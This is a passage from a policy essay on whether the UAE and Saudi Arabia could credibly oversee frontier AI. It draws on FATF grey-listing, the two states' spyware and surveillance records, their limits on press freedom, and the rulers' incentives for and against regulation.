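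The action plan that came with the listing required the UAE to improve its supervision of estate agents and dealers in precious metals, find out who really owned companies, investigate more cases and cooperate more with foreign investigators. The UAE had already opened a national office in 2021 to coordinate this work, and Dubai had created a specialised money-laundering court. Fines and prosecutions rose. FATF assessors visited to confirm the changes, and FATF removed the UAE from the list in February 2024.

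The threat of economic damage probably mattered more than the damage itself. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But foreign direct investment in the UAE reached a record in 2022, so the country seems to have avoided most of that loss. Its leaders still wanted to get off the list, presumably because looking careless for long would harm a financial centre.

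The reforms satisfied the assessors, but others were less convinced, and Dubai still attracted dirty money. In April 2024 the European Parliament objected to removing the UAE from the EU's own high-risk list, and the EU did not remove it until 2025. In May 2024 an international group of journalists published *Dubai Unlocked*, which used leaked property records to identify alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of homes in Dubai.

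No international body assesses how well countries oversee AI and lists those that fail, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for controls on money laundering. An AI equivalent could start with simple questions, such as whether a government knows about every very large training run on its territory and has staff who can test the resulting model. The list would matter only if chip suppliers, insurers or large developers responded to it, as banks do to the FATF's grey list.

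### Spyware, ToTok and Twitter

Both governments have a record of using technology against critics, which affects whether a developer would admit their inspectors. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Emirati rights activist Ahmed Mansoor had received text messages designed to install Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It concluded that the UAE government was the likely operator. An Emirati court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 for insulting the state and spreading false information.

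In 2021 the English High Court found, on the balance of probabilities, that agents of Dubai or the UAE had used Pegasus spyware to hack the phones of Princess Haya and five of her associates, including two of her lawyers. It held that the agents had the express or implied authority of her former husband, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who is Dubai's ruler and the UAE's Prime Minister. He denied the allegations and said the findings rested on an incomplete picture.

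In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The app's makers denied spying, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said that Emirati law prohibited unlawful interception. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then found company records listing G42 as the sole registered shareholder of the firm behind ToTok. The records do not show that G42 helped anyone spy, but a tenant might still distrust a promise from G42 to monitor only chips.

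Saudi Arabia obtained private data from inside an American technology company. According to US prosecutors, a Saudi employee of Twitter, Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 on behalf of Saudi officials, then left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. In 2022 a California jury convicted another former employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

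In 2018 Citizen Lab also concluded with high confidence that a Pegasus operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. When newspapers published a wider investigation of Pegasus in 2021, both governments denied the allegations. A Saudi official said the kingdom's policies did not condone such practices, and the Emirati foreign ministry called the claims about the UAE "categorically false".

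Democracies including Spain and Poland have also bought Pegasus. But Spain's government dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022 after the hacking of Catalan politicians became public, and Poland's parliament opened an inquiry. Nobody in the UAE or Saudi Arabia is known to have lost their job over the cases above.

This history makes some inspections much riskier than others for a frontier developer. An official with access to a live chatbot's servers might read what dissidents type into it. Foreign companies would more easily accept a law that limited inspectors to data on power use, chip activity and safety test results, which would reveal little about any user.

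### Courts, press and the missing leak

In countries with a free press, outsiders often learn about a weak regulator from a lawsuit, a journalist or an angry employee. Gulf governments have made all three less likely to expose one. The advocacy group Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE and Saudi Arabia below 160th out of 180 for press freedom in 2025. Emirati law sets a minimum sentence of one year in prison for spreading false news online, and the offence can include contradicting official announcements. If a ministry had announced that a model passed a test, an engineer who revealed that it had failed would take a serious risk.

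A Saudi case shows how little the courts protect critics. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his social media posts and YouTube activity. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News he was ashamed of this and blamed bad laws, but said he could not tell a judge to ignore them. The courts later changed the sentence to 30 years in prison. The crown prince's explanation is hard to reconcile with a system in which a royal order has set aside an article of the Basic Law.

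Readers would therefore have to rely more on the regulators' own reports than they do in Britain or the United States, and would have fewer ways to check them. Foreign inspectors with the right to publish could partly fill this gap, because they would not depend on Gulf courts or newspapers.

### Does concentrated power make a better regulator?

*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) makes the best-documented case that an absolute monarchy can oversee frontier AI. It draws on 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials to compare how the UAE and Kuwait introduced AI into government. In the UAE, concentrated authority and credible sanctions helped turn pilot projects into hundreds of working services. Dubai, for example, ordered its agencies to join a shared data system and made one office responsible for monitoring them. Kuwait had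 similar resources, but each ministry could veto data sharing, and most AI projects remained pilots.

The study shows that Emirati leaders can make agencies follow a rule. But the agencies were following orders to adopt AI, which the leaders wanted anyway, so the study does not show that the leaders would enforce a rule against their own interests. Albous and colleagues conclude that efficiency targets serve society only when backed by enforceable safeguards. Kuwait also illustrates the commitment problem, since its emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024, three months before the interviews began.

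China is a stronger example of an authoritarian government restraining AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required developers of public chatbots to assess their security and register with the authorities, and officials had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. The assessments concentrate on political content. This suggests that a centralised state can build a licensing system quickly but will use it first to look for the dangers its rulers fear most.

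Central power is useful only if the people who need bad news can get it. The Soviet Union had complete control of its nuclear industry and still failed to make it safe. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 revealed dangerous features of the reactor type later used at Chernobyl. The authorities did not tell Chernobyl's operators what they had learned, so the operators were unprepared for the 1986 accident.

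Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, expects the danger to come from Gulf governments themselves, arguing that AI without adequate safeguards could strengthen their ability to suppress dissent, given their record of surveillance and of pursuing critics abroad. Their AI strategies mention ethics but give more weight to economic growth, and most of the rules are not binding. She also expects little pressure from the US government, which wants to sell American technology and keep China out. She thinks it is too early to judge how well the Gulf's approach to AI governance works.

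These positions are more compatible than they look. Albous and colleagues explain why a Gulf ruler's order is likely to take effect, and Toukan explains what that order might be. Chavez lists centralised government, which appeals to American officials, among the reasons the two countries became early AI partners, but it would serve a strict safety regulator or a surveillance programme equally well. The disagreement is over how much rulers will want a strict safety regulator when no outsider can insist on one.

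### What the rulers stand to gain and lose

The rulers' own safety is probably their strongest motive for overseeing frontier AI. In 2012, an attack with the Shamoon virus wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco. In 2017, hackers got into the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where they could have caused an explosion. After these attacks, and with a hostile Iran across the Gulf, rulers have good reason to want to know whether a model in a local data centre can break into power stations and who could steal it. But the intelligence services could tell them this in secret, so rulers have much more reason to have models inspected than to publish the findings.

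A good relationship with Washington matters too. If American officials made independent safety testing a condition of renewing G42's chip approval in April 2027, the company would probably accept it as quickly as it gave up Huawei equipment.

Some investors and tenants would welcome evidence that a host country can handle an accident, because a disaster at one site could lead governments to restrict all sites. But few developers are likely to choose a country because its inspectors are strict, and some might avoid it for that reason.

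Lost revenue is a fairly weak objection to ordering a temporary halt. If the 100,000 or so chips in Stargate UAE's first stage each rented for $3 an hour, a 30-day halt would cost about $216 million, a small sum for Abu Dhabi, which has a sovereign fund of about $1 trillion. The emirate would worry more that OpenAI or another tenant would move its next project elsewhere.

Concern for status could both encourage and discourage oversight. A respected testing institute would help the UAE's image as host of the 2028 summit. But Emirati and Saudi leaders have presented AI as proof that their countries can prosper after oil, and publicly stopping a flagship project would embarrass the people who launched it.

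The security services are likely to resist some kinds of oversight. They can use AI to search surveillance footage, translate intercepted calls and find weaknesses in foreign networks. A regulator that tested every powerful model for hacking ability would be examining tools the services might want to keep, and it would probably have to exempt those tools. The exemption would be easy to broaden in countries where the same people direct security and AI investment.

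Competition between the two countries adds to the pressure against regulation, because each government could now worry that a safety law would send developers to the other. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has refused most government contracts to foreign companies without a regional headquarters in the kingdom, a policy that mainly targets firms based in Dubai. Relations worsened in December 2025, when the Saudi-led coalition bombed a shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla that it said contained weapons from the UAE. The UAE denied that the cargo included weapons.

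A developer might well move across the border to avoid an approval process that delayed its product by months, but it would be unlikely to move to avoid a few hours of paperwork reporting a very large training run. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could also adopt the same notification rule through the Gulf Cooperation Council, to which both belong, so that neither could attract the other's tenants by not requiring notification.
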